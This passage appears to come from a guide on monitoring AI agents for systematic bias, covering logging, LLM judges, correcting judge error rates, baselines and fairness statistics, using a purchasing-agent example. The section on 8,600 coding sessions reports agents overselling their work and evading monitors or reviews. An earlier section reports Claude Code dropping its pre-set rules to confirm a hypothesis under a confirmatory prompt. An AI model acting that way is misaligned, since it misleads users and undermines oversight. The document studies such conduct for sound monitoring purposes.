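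### Cost, scattered records and privacy

Recording everything an agent does is expensive. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) imagine a bank whose agents sign up new clients, and argue that storing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractical. They suggest logging less detail and monitoring high-risk uses more heavily. They also point to network security, where companies may log only one data packet in a thousand.

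The purchasing company could save money by keeping a row like the one above for every task and full transcripts for only a random sample, since a row takes up very little space compared with a transcript. Sampling the proposals themselves would slow detection. If the company kept one order in ten, it would have 20 a week, and it would take more than 11 weeks to collect the 229 cases it needs on average to detect a 60% lean.

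A company that samples some tasks more heavily than others also has to store each task's chance of selection. If it keeps transcripts of every urgent order and one in ten routine orders, it should count each sampled routine order ten times when it estimates an overall rate. Pinterest's system makes the same kind of adjustment because it samples more of the content likely to break the rules.

Rao and colleagues found that practitioners also struggle to combine logs when the parts of a system run in different places. According to one work they cite, communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant. The purchasing agent's model provider, search tool and ordering software may each hold part of the record, so the company needs to attach the same session number to the records in all three.

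Outcomes often arrive late or cost a lot to collect, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite. The company can begin counting choices without outcome data, but it will have less evidence on whether a lean does harm.

More complete records carry a greater privacy risk. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Removing names may not be enough, because timestamps and details of an agent's activity could still identify its user. Coarser records are safer but allow fewer slices. For example, if the company replaced "Friday, 9:14, Leeds office" with "week 12, northern branch", it couldn't find a bias that affected only Leeds.

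These findings show which problems practitioners report, but not how common each problem is.

### Record-keeping under EU law

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Providers, which develop the systems, and deployers, which use them, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates. High-risk uses include filtering job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness, so these rules would generally cover an agent that shortlists candidates, but probably not the purchasing agent.

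These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments delaying many of the high-risk rules are now in force. The Council of the EU's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The logging duties are in those sections.

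A log could satisfy the Act and still be useless for detecting systematic bias. For most systems, the Act specifies the purposes logs must serve, such as identifying risks, but not the exact fields they must contain. A provider could reasonably decide not to log the options the agent rejected.

Companies may also need sensitive data for these checks. An employer can't directly test whether its agent treats ethnic groups differently without some information about applicants' ethnicity. The amendments help a little. According to Orrick, they extend the legal basis for certain bias-detection processing under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law.

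### Turning text into features

A supplier's name is already a category, so the company can count it directly. To count anything in the agent's explanations, someone first has to code them, which means assigning each text a category or a score.

Fixed rules work well when a feature has a recognisable form. A rule might search each explanation for "delivery" or "days" and mark it as mentioning speed. It always gives the same text the same label, so it can't cause a change in the count unless somebody edits the rule. But rules miss wording they don't list, so one that looks for "reliable" will not match "A has never let us down".

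For features that depend on meaning, such as whether an explanation exaggerates A's advantages, a company can use an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores an agent's outputs. The judge needs a written rubric that defines the feature and gives examples, including borderline ones. Replacing the supplier names with codes before the judge reads the text would also be sensible, because a judge built on the same model as the agent may also favor A.

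Rules and judges require someone to name the feature in advance, but embeddings can help when nobody knows what to look for. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then sorts the texts into groups. In k-means, a common method, the analyst chooses the number of groups and the algorithm places a starting centre for each. It assigns every text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

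The groups have no names, so someone has to read a few texts from each and work out what they share. Suppose the company clusters 1,000 of the agent's explanations and finds a group of 90 about avoiding split deliveries, 80 of which propose A. Perhaps the agent assumes that B ships large orders in several parts. That assumption might explain much of the lean toward A, and the company probably wouldn't have thought to count explanations that mention split deliveries.

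It might also be an accident. An analyst who looks through dozens of clusters will probably find one with a lopsided split, and the clusters may reflect the length or language of the texts more than anything the company cares about. The clusters can also change when the company reruns the algorithm with new data. Clustering is therefore best used to suggest features. Once someone has noticed the concern about split deliveries, they can write a rule or rubric for it and count how often it appears in new proposals.

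### How the choice of feature decides the finding

When a set of categories leaves out a type of error, a judge may record that error under another category, as happened with the ordering agent in Singapore. Its LLM judge could mark a conversation down for misunderstanding the customer's intent, poor personalisation or straying from the brand's voice, but it had no category for errors in the shopping cart or in the step where the customer confirms the order. Across 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes describing such errors, and in 113 of those cases it marked the conversation down for brand voice.

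Anyone reading the totals would have concluded that the agent had a problem with its tone. Zhang and colleagues recovered the information by sorting the notes with keywords. A company that uses a judge should keep the judge's written comments as well as its labels, because the comments are a good place to look for missing categories.

Whether a change appears at all can also depend on the feature. In the experiment from *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* mentioned earlier, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent ran the test 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with the confirmatory prompt, which asked for results that supported the hypothesis.

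With the neutral prompt, an average of 18.7% of the estimates in each Claude Code run were negative and statistically significant, as the hypothesis predicts. With the confirmatory prompt, the average was 26.0%, but the difference could be due to chance. However, the number of Claude Code runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20. For Codex, the number rose much less, from 3 to 5.

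Someone who monitored only a third feature, the choice of method, would have reached a different conclusion again and raised an alarm about both agents. The share of Claude Code's models that used ordinary least squares, a standard regression method, fell from 60% to 22%. Codex's methods also changed, often in the opposite direction, although its conclusions hardly changed.

The researchers found the likely reason by looking at how Claude Code got from its estimates to its verdict. With the neutral prompt, 10 of its 20 conclusions quoted a rule it had set in advance, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. With the confirmatory prompt, only 2 did. Twelve of the confirmatory plans stated no rule, and at least 10 of those runs supported the hypothesis. It is fairly easy to code whether a conclusion quotes a rule, and the researchers did so with text-matching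 rules that they audited by hand.

It therefore makes sense to code more than one stage of the agent's work. For the purchasing agent, that could mean the suppliers it looked up, the one it proposed and the reason it gave. But each extra feature adds a chance of a false alarm, so a company shouldn't count everything it can think of.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose the company wants to know how often the agent makes a claim about a supplier that nothing in the session supports, such as "B often delivers late", and the true rate is 2%. An LLM judge correctly flags 90% of the cases with such a claim (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 97% of the cases without one (its specificity).

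Out of 1,000 proposals, 20 contain an unsupported claim, and the judge flags 18 of them. It also wrongly flags 3% of the 980 clean proposals, or about 29. It therefore flags about 47 proposals in total, a rate of 4.7%, which is more than twice the true rate of 2%.

Now suppose the provider updates the judge and its specificity falls to 95%. The judge flags 49 clean proposals along with the same 18 real cases, and the reported rate rises to 6.7%. A dashboard would show the problem growing by about 40%, although the agent has not changed.

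In general:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the original judge, that is (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or 2%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for LLM judges, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from human-labelled examples.

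For a rare feature, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. If the judge's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the reported rate would only drop from 4.7% to 4.5%. Dobi and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the true rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of clean items. About half of its flags are then mistakes. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate, and applies the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the reported rate. In the purchasing example, the false positive rate is nearly two thirds of the reported rate.

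#### How many labels the correction needs

The correction depends on good estimates of the judge's accuracy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 pairs that people had labelled similar and 91 of the 94 they had labelled dissimilar, a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. These rates are close to those of the invented judge above.

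But with only three errors in 94, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. If this judge reported a rate of 4.7%, the corrected rate might be around 4%, or it might be zero. The study recalculated its corrected rates 10,000 times, varying both the papers in the sample and the judge's error rates, and reported the resulting range. This presents the uncertainty honestly but doesn't reduce it. To estimate a 3% false positive rate to within half a percentage point, the company would need people to label about 4,500 clean proposals.

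Reading only the proposals the judge flags would take less work. In the purchasing example, reviewers would read nine or ten proposals a week and could remove the false positives without knowing the judge's specificity. The company would be left with 18 confirmed cases per 1,000 proposals. It would still have trouble estimating how many cases the judge had missed, because only about 2 of the 953 unflagged proposals contain an unsupported claim.

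#### When the correction fails

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags real and clean cases at the same rate. Because the correction divides by J, a J of 0.1 multiplies any error in the numerator by ten.

Zhang and colleagues point out that no formula can recover the true defect rate from a check that always reports zero. In one batch of 100 conversations with the Singapore ordering agent, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic check that decided whether a conversation passed flagged none. The designers had connected this check only to crashes and a few fixed tests, so the LLM judge's scores had no effect on it.

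J can also depend on which model's output the judge is marking. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the same judge mark two models' answers to biology questions. Its J was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Using one set of error rates for both models can produce a confident conclusion that the worse model is better. The purchasing company would run a similar risk if it replaced the model behind its agent and kept correcting with error rates measured on the old one.

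### Telling a changed judge from a changed agent

When the reported rate goes from 4.7% to 6.7%, the company needs to know whether the agent or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) suggests keeping a fixed set of human-labeled examples, called anchors, and having the current judge re-score them at regular intervals. Because the anchors never change, any change in their scores must come from the judge.

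Li tested this with two real changes to a judge. In the first, a newer version of Google's Gemini replaced the old one without notice, and the method identified a changed judge in all 60 runs. In the second, a stricter scoring prompt made the monitored system appear to get worse. The method correctly attributed this to the judge in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset. When the anchors and the main monitor both raise an alarm at about the same time, the method always attributes it to the judge, so a real fault in the agent could go unnoticed until someone fixes the judge.

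There also have to be enough anchors to reveal a change in specificity. With 1,000 clean anchors, a fall from 97% to 95% would raise the number of false flags from about 30 to about 50, which is fairly easy to notice. With 100, the number would rise from about three to about five, which is harder to notice.

A new judge may be stricter or more lenient than the old one, and the difference can depend on which proposals it judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three models as judges of machine-learning research proposals. The new version of Qwen was more lenient. The new version of Gemma was stricter on a specially built set of anchors, but the difference was much smaller, and possibly zero, on a broader set. This suggests that anchors should resemble the agent's ordinary proposals.

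The new version of Mistral-Small was the most troubling because it gave 93% of the research proposals the same score, while still writing specific comments about each one. Recalibration can't restore differences that the scores no longer contain. Zhang and Yang recommend adjusting the scores if a judge has only become stricter or more lenient, re-scoring the old items if it now ranks them differently, and not using the judge if it has stopped distinguishing between them. They find that about 200 calls to the judge are enough to tell which has happened. That may be enough for a score that applies to every item, but it would often be too few for a yes-or-no feature with a false positive rate of 3%.

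Anchors can miss judge errors that arise because the proposals have changed. If the purchasing agent's new model writes longer and more confident explanations, the same judge may make more mistakes on them, and the old anchors will show no change. Pinterest checks for changes in both the judge and the items by re-testing its judge on labelled examples and sending a random sample of current items to people. After an alert, staff have the judge label the same items again and send the most influential ones to experts before they accept that the rate has changed. These checks require the original text, which is another reason to store more than the labels.

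### Misbehaviour rates from 8,600 coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation Transluce, illustrates what an LLM judge can measure and how far to trust it. Transluce used Claude Opus 5 to judge about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work.

The judge looked for two behaviours. Overselling means giving the user a better impression of the work than the evidence supports, for instance by claiming that tests passed when the agent never ran them. Monitor evasion means weakening a check or review without permission. A case was severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as deploying unreviewed code.

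| Behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Overselling appears in a third of public sessions or in fewer than one in fifty, depending on how strict the threshold is for counting a case.

Transluce had another model draft the rubrics from descriptions and annotated examples, and the researchers then rewrote them by hand where necessary. They ran the rubrics on 100 random sessions, checked severe cases themselves and compared the results with a small hand-labelled set. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company, argue against each severe verdict, and used the disagreements to revise the rubrics again.

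Most of this work focused on false positives, which is the right priority for such rare behaviours. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of clean sessions could produce the severe rates in SWE-chat even if there were no real cases. The judge found almost no severe monitor evasion in 3,671 of Transluce's own sessions, so it can't have produced many false positives there, which is somewhat reassuring. If it was equally accurate on SWE-chat, nearly all of the 1.9% is real. But Fiedler's results are a reason not to assume equal accuracy, since the public sessions involve different users and kinds of work.

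Missed cases are harder to assess because the second model reviewed only sessions that the judge had already flagged as severe. Transluce also found that omissions, such as never starting a required review, were harder to detect than active misbehaviour, because the judge had to check the whole transcript. The true rates could therefore be higher.

The severe evasion rate also depends heavily on one user, who accounted for 41 of roughly 95 cases. Without those cases, the rate would be about 1.1%. Transluce suggests that this user's sessions may have contained unusually explicit review rules, which gave the agents more rules to break. Many other sessions required no review, so evasion could not occur in them. They resemble the orders that only A can fill, and including them in the rate understates how often agents evade review when it is required.

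Comparing models raises the same problem. The judge found overselling in 62% of the sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17% of those with Claude Opus 4.7. Each figure comes from fewer than 50 sessions, and people may have given the two models quite different tasks. Transluce warns against ranking the models on this evidence and says that a fair comparison would need to give both the same tasks.

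## Choosing what to compare the proposals with

Suppose the purchasing company has coded a week of proposals and found that 120 of the 200 were for supplier A. Whether this shows bias depends on the baseline, the pattern the company would expect. If it expects 100, the agent favors A. But if A is the faster supplier and half the week's orders were urgent, 120 may be the right number.

The company could take its baseline from several places, each with its own blind spot:

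| Baseline | What it can reveal | What it can conceal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own past | A change in behaviour | A bias present from the first day |
| An earlier version | The effect of an upgrade | A bias that both versions share |
| Human decisions on matched tasks | A preference peculiar to the agent | A bias that people have too |
| The pool of eligible options | A preference among options that would all do | A bias in which options get into the pool |
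| Later outcomes | Choices that turn out badly | Harm that the outcome measure leaves out |
| An explicit policy target | Any departure from the policy | A mistake in the policy |

### The agent's past and earlier versions

The agent's past proposals are the easiest baseline because they are already in the log, but comparing new proposals with them can't reveal a lean that has been there since launch. The statistical checks in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) compare each document with the others in the same run, or each run with the rest of the fleet. These checks are good for finding an unusual run, but they can miss a lean toward A that every run shares.

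Some shopping agents have a bias that is both large and stable. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had agents choose from eight products in a mock online shop, with the positions on the page shuffled at random. An agent that ignored position would therefore pick each position about equally often, but moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. The researchers ran the experiment in early August 2025 and again in late September, and found no significant change in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. Comparing the September results with those from August would therefore not have revealed the bias.

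An earlier version of the agent is a useful baseline after an upgrade. While Allouah and colleagues were writing their paper, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. With the same products on sale, one fitness watch lost about 25 percentage points of market share, and a slight bias against the top row became a clear bias toward it. The comparison shows that the upgrade changed the agent's choices, but not which version chose better watches.

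It can also be hard to tell a new bias from the correction of an old one. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of job applicants who were identical except for their names, with about 24,000 pairs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back applicants with distinctively White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured the Black names by 0.6 points. An employer that upgraded from one to the other would have measured a shift of 2.7 points toward Black applicants, which might look alarming. Compared with equal treatment, 2.1 points of that shift corrected the old bias and 0.6 points were a small bias in the other direction.

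### A standing bias in a health-risk algorithm

The best-known example of a standing bias is in a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

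The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted the next year's medical costs well, as its manufacturer intended. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, averaging $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients at the median score. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs each year than White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because of barriers to getting care, so the scores understated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients.

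A monitor that compared each year's scores with the previous year's would probably have missed the bias, because the bias didn't depend on anything changing. Checking the predictions against later costs wouldn't have helped either. Obermeyer and colleagues used illness as the baseline instead, and estimated that closing the gap in health would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

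Human review did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band. Changing what the algorithm predicted did far more. When the researchers and manufacturer replaced cost with an index that combined health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

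The purchasing company could make the same kind of mistake if it judged its agent on invoice prices. If B's prices include delivery and A's don't, a bias toward A would look like an effort to save money.

### Human decisions on matched tasks

The company could use the suppliers its managers chose before it had an agent as a baseline, but only if the managers and the agent faced the same kinds of order. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) points out that comparisons of recruiters with language models often rely on observational data or different settings, and suggests giving both the same invented candidates. The company could ask managers to choose suppliers for a random sample of this week's orders. They should choose before seeing the agent's proposals, since the analysts in Anthropic's trial usually followed their agent.

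A human baseline is good at exposing preferences that only models have. The models in *AI-AI Bias* (2024) favoured text written by other language models. People given similar choices generally preferred the product descriptions written by humans, so better writing may not explain the models' preference there. However, people leaned toward GPT-4's abstracts of scientific papers. The researchers call this comparison preliminary because the sample was small.

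Comparing an agent with people is much worse at exposing biases that people share. The study by Gao and colleagues follows the design of a field experiment in which 108 large US employers favoured applicants with White names by 1.6 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is only half a point larger than theirs, and an agent that treated everyone equally would appear biased in favour of Black applicants when compared with those employers. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) avoids this problem by using two baselines. It classifies a model's answer to a psychology question as rational, human-like (irrational, but the most common answer among people) or neither.

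An agent may also match the human baseline because it has copied that baseline. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) found that language models imitated human choices described to them, even when the description was a scientific paper that labelled those choices as biased. The models imitated people about as much when the human experiment had fewer than 50 participants as when it had more than 10,000, but they did so less when it meant losing money. So if the purchasing agent reads old orders before making a proposal, its agreement with the managers is weak evidence that either is right.

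### Eligible options and later outcomes

Some orders can go only to A, so it makes sense to compare the agent's choices with the options it had. Discrimination researchers call this benchmark analysis. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of comparing the minority share of loan recipients with the minority share of applicants above a certain credit rating. The result depends on which applicants count as qualified.

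The comparison also depends on who compiles the pool. Suppose either supplier could fill all 200 orders, but the agent never looks up B for 40 of them. It proposes A for those 40 and splits the other 160 evenly, so A gets 120. If the company takes the agent's search results as the list of options, it will expect A to get all 40 of those orders and half of the other 160, which is also 120, and will find no skew. Police records have the same defect because they cover only people whom officers have detained. If officers discriminate in whom they detain, an analysis of what happened next can severely underestimate the bias, according to *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020). The company should take its list of eligible suppliers from a source other than the agent's searches, such as the catalogue.

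Later outcomes can show whether a lean does any harm. The economist Gary Becker proposed an outcome test for lending. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than White borrowers, the bank may be holding minority borrowers to a higher standard for approval. In the purchasing example, if B's orders arrived on time far more often than A's, the agent might be giving B only orders with no risk of delay.

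However, averages can mislead here too. In an example from Jung and colleagues, White applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying a loan, and Black applicants either a 99% or a 50% chance. A bank that approves everyone with at least a 90% chance applies the same rule to both groups. But its White borrowers repay 95% of the time and its Black borrowers 99%, so someone using the test would wrongly infer a double standard.

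Complaints are another outcome that is easy to collect. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an agent that interviews job applicants by video. Human ratings of the interviews improved between March and August 2026, after an adjustment described below. Support tickets about interviews also fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. Comparing the two kinds of ticket removes the effect of anything that changes both equally, such as growth in the number of users. But only some dissatisfied users complain, and a change in who uses the agent could change how many do. Zhang and Esposito therefore treat the tickets as evidence that the agent improved, but not of how much it improved.

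### When the mix of tasks changes

With any of these baselines, a mix shift can make the totals misleading. Suppose the shares in the earlier example, 80% of urgent orders and 40% of routine ones, are what A should properly get. Here are three possible weeks:

| Week | Urgent orders to A | Routine orders to A | All orders to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual mix | 40 of 50 (80%) | 60 of 150 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
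| More urgent orders | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Fewer urgent orders, with a lean | 18 of 20 (90%) | 82 of 180 (46%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

The second week shows the mix shift from that example. In the third, the agent favours A in both groups, but the total is exactly 50% because there are so few urgent orders. A company that watched only the total would investigate the second week instead of the third.

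The usual remedy is standardization, which means applying each week's group rates to one fixed mix of tasks. Epidemiologists use it to compare populations of different ages. With the usual mix of 25% urgent and 75% routine orders, the formula is:

standardized share = 0.25 × urgent rate + 0.75 × routine rate

The second week comes to 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.40, or 50%. The third comes to 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.456, or about 57%. The company can also calculate how many orders A should have received given the mix that arrived. For the third week, that is 16 urgent and 72 routine orders, a total of 88, so A received 12 more than expected. The company would need a statistical test to judge whether the 12 extra orders could be due to chance.

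The third week shows a milder effect related to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. This has already caused problems in evaluating language models. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model to be fairer on one attribute made it less fair on others. The overall scores showed no such harm, but separating the questions by context revealed significantly worse results on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

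Splitting the data also leaves less of it in each group. With only 20 urgent orders, an observed rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 99%. Sometimes the adjustment barely matters. *Correction and Corruption* (2026), a study of how language models fix or introduce errors, found that reweighting questions by length moved its overall prediction by about half a percentage point. It is probably best to standardize for the one or two features that affect the choice most, adding others only if there is reason to suspect them.

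The mix of reviewers can also shift. In the interviewing study, two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter one joined partway through, the average scores stopped rising, so the agent appeared to have stopped improving. Zhang and Esposito used the shared batches to estimate how strict each reviewer was and remove the difference. The adjusted scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the period.

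### When an adjustment removes the bias

Standardization assumes that the agent does not affect how orders are grouped. Suppose instead that the agent decides which orders count as urgent. There are the usual 50 urgent and 150 routine orders that week, but the agent labels 50 of the routine ones as urgent. It then proposes A for 80 of the 100 orders it labelled urgent and 40 of the 100 it labelled routine, so A gets 120 orders.

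These are the same numbers as in the second week of the table above. Standardization would bring the share back down to 50%, but this time the adjustment would be wrong, because the agent favours A through the labels. Nothing in the agent's own records distinguishes the two situations. The company needs a measure of urgency that the agent can't affect, such as a delivery date that the branch entered before the agent saw the order.

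American discrimination law has dealt with a similar problem. In 1955, the Duke Power Company began requiring a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court found that the requirement had little to do with job performance and was therefore illegal, whatever the company had intended. Jung and colleagues consider a statistician who compares only employees with the same education. Much of the racial gap would disappear, because the diploma requirement produced it.

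They call this included-variable bias. Avoiding it by adjusting for fewer variables can increase the more familiar omitted-variable bias, which comes from leaving out something relevant. Both matter in their analysis of 2.2 million police stops in New York, where stopped Black and Hispanic pedestrians had about 1.7 times the odds of being frisked that stopped White pedestrians had. That figure makes no allowance for legitimate reasons to frisk someone. Adjusting for everything the police recorded before the frisk lowers it to about 1.2, but this treats every recorded detail as a legitimate reason.

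Jung and colleagues propose adjusting only for the estimated chance that the person was carrying a weapon, because finding weapons was the purpose of a frisk. With this adjustment, the disparities were substantially larger than the standard adjustment had suggested. The purchasing company could likewise estimate how likely each supplier was to deliver on time, and compare orders with similar estimates. This method requires a clear objective and good outcome data, so it would be harder to apply to an agent that writes reports.

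### Deciding which pattern would be right

Even with perfect data, people can disagree about what an unbiased pattern is. The standard example is COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than White defendants to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups, which is called calibration. Both were right about the data, and *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) explains that no system can have both calibration and equal error rates unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

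The same conflict can arise in purchasing. Suppose the agent decides which orders need express delivery, which costs extra. The northern and southern branches each send 100 orders, of which 60 in the north and 30 in the south are truly urgent:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Truly urgent orders | 60 | 30 |
| Orders sent express | 60 | 30 |
| Express orders that were truly urgent | 48 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
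| Urgent orders that went express | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Routine orders sent express by mistake | 12 of 40 (30%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |

An express label is equally reliable in both branches, and urgent orders have the same chance of going express. But a routine order in the north is more than three times as likely to incur the extra charge as one in the south, and the northern manager could reasonably complain about that. The southern manager could complain that the north gets twice as many express deliveries, but giving each branch 45 would mean ignoring which orders are urgent.

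Philosophers and computer scientists have not agreed on which measure of fairness to use. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal false positive rates are the wrong measure of fairness. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proposes a compromise in which the scores are calibrated and the yes-or-no decisions based on them have equal error rates.

An agent's proposals can also be compared with what its user asked for. When Allouah and colleagues told their shopping agents to prioritise price, the agents became several times more sensitive to it. Sellers of expensive products would presumably lose sales, but the buyer would be getting what they requested. When told to ignore position, the agents kept most of their position bias, which is a failure by the buyer's own standard. The user's stated criteria seem like the best default comparison for purchasing, but they are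 a poor one for hiring, where a manager's criteria may themselves be discriminatory. They can also conflict with a company's wider interests. A branch that wants fast delivery will favour supplier A, while the company may want an even split to avoid depending on one supplier.

Whatever the company decides, it should write the target down before it looks at the data. Otherwise it can search for a comparison that gives the answer it wants. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, describe two ways to do this: testing many groups and reporting only some, or trying many measures of fairness and reporting only one. They simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would find a disparity in about 50 of these attributes by chance. A company could mislead readers by leaving those 50 out of its report, as could a critic by reporting only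 those.

Meding and Hagendorff point to a remedy from science, where researchers register their plans with a neutral party before they collect data. This works better against selective reporting of groups than against picking whichever measure gives the preferred result. They think countermeasures against the second practice are still at an early stage.

For the purchasing company, the written target might be that A should get 80% of urgent orders and 40% of routine ones, counting only orders that both suppliers can fill and taking urgency from the branch's form. The company should also write down which slices to check and how large a departure from the target it will tolerate. AWS's *Bias drift for models in production* describes a monitoring tool that uses such a tolerance. It raises an alert when there is high statistical confidence that a bias measure is outside a range set by the customer,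 such as −0.1 to 0.1. The width of the range is also a policy choice. If the company allowed A's share to be anywhere within ten points of 50%, it would accept A permanently getting 60% of the orders.

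## Testing a batch of proposals for skew

An unbiased agent will rarely split 200 orders exactly 100 to 100, so the purchasing company needs to know how much the count varies by chance before it treats 120 proposals for A as evidence of bias.

If each order independently has a 50% chance of going to A, the standard error of the weekly count is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.07 orders. The actual count is 20 above the expected 100, or 2.83 standard errors. An unbiased agent's count would be at least that far from 100, in either direction, in about 0.5% of weeks. This two-sided p-value of 0.005 is well below the customary 5% level, so the result is statistically significant.

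The p-value isn't the probability that the agent is unbiased, because that probability also depends on how common biased agents are. If one agent in 100 had a 60% lean, the factor of 56 calculated earlier for a week with 120 proposals for A would raise the odds of a lean from 1:99 to about 56:99, a probability of 36%. The test also can't show why an agent leans, and if the baseline is wrong, perhaps because of a mix shift, an agent with no lean may appear to have one.

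### Size and significance

A p-value depends on both the size of the lean and the number of proposals, so it can't stand in for either. These three results show the difference:

| Proposals for A | Share | 95% confidence interval | Standard errors from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% | 0.9 |
| 120 of 200 | 60% | 53% to 67% | 2.8 |
| 10,200 of 20,000 | 51% | 50.3% to 51.7% | 2.8 |

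The second and third results are equally significant, but the second is a lean of ten percentage points and the third is a lean of only one, which the company might reasonably ignore. The first result is also a ten-point lean, but an unbiased agent would lean at least that far about half the time. The company should therefore report the share and its confidence interval alongside the p-value.

The intervals in the table use Wilson's method. The textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, works badly for small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that with fewer than 50 cases and a high true share, the formula's 95% intervals could contain the true value 60% of the time or less. This problem matters more for rare features, such as unsupported claims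 about a supplier, than for features with a share near 50%.

The company can also build its written tolerance into the test. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes how AWS's monitoring service calculates how likely the data would be if two distributions differed by no more than a chosen amount. If the purchasing company tolerates a lean of three points, it would compare the 120 proposals with 106 instead of 100. The count is 1.98 standard errors above that limit. If the true lean were exactly three points, a count at least that high would have about a 2.4% chance, so the company would still raise an alarm. It would not raise one for 10,200 out of 20,000, because 51% is within the tolerance.

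### The population stability index

Many machine-learning teams use a different measure, the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people on whom a credit model was built. If p is a category's share of the new data and q is its share of the baseline, then

PSI = sum over categories of (p − q) × ln(p/q)

Every category whose share has changed adds a positive amount, whether the share rose or fell. In the purchasing example, A adds (0.6 − 0.5) × ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.018, and B adds (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4/0.5), or 0.022. The total is about 0.04.

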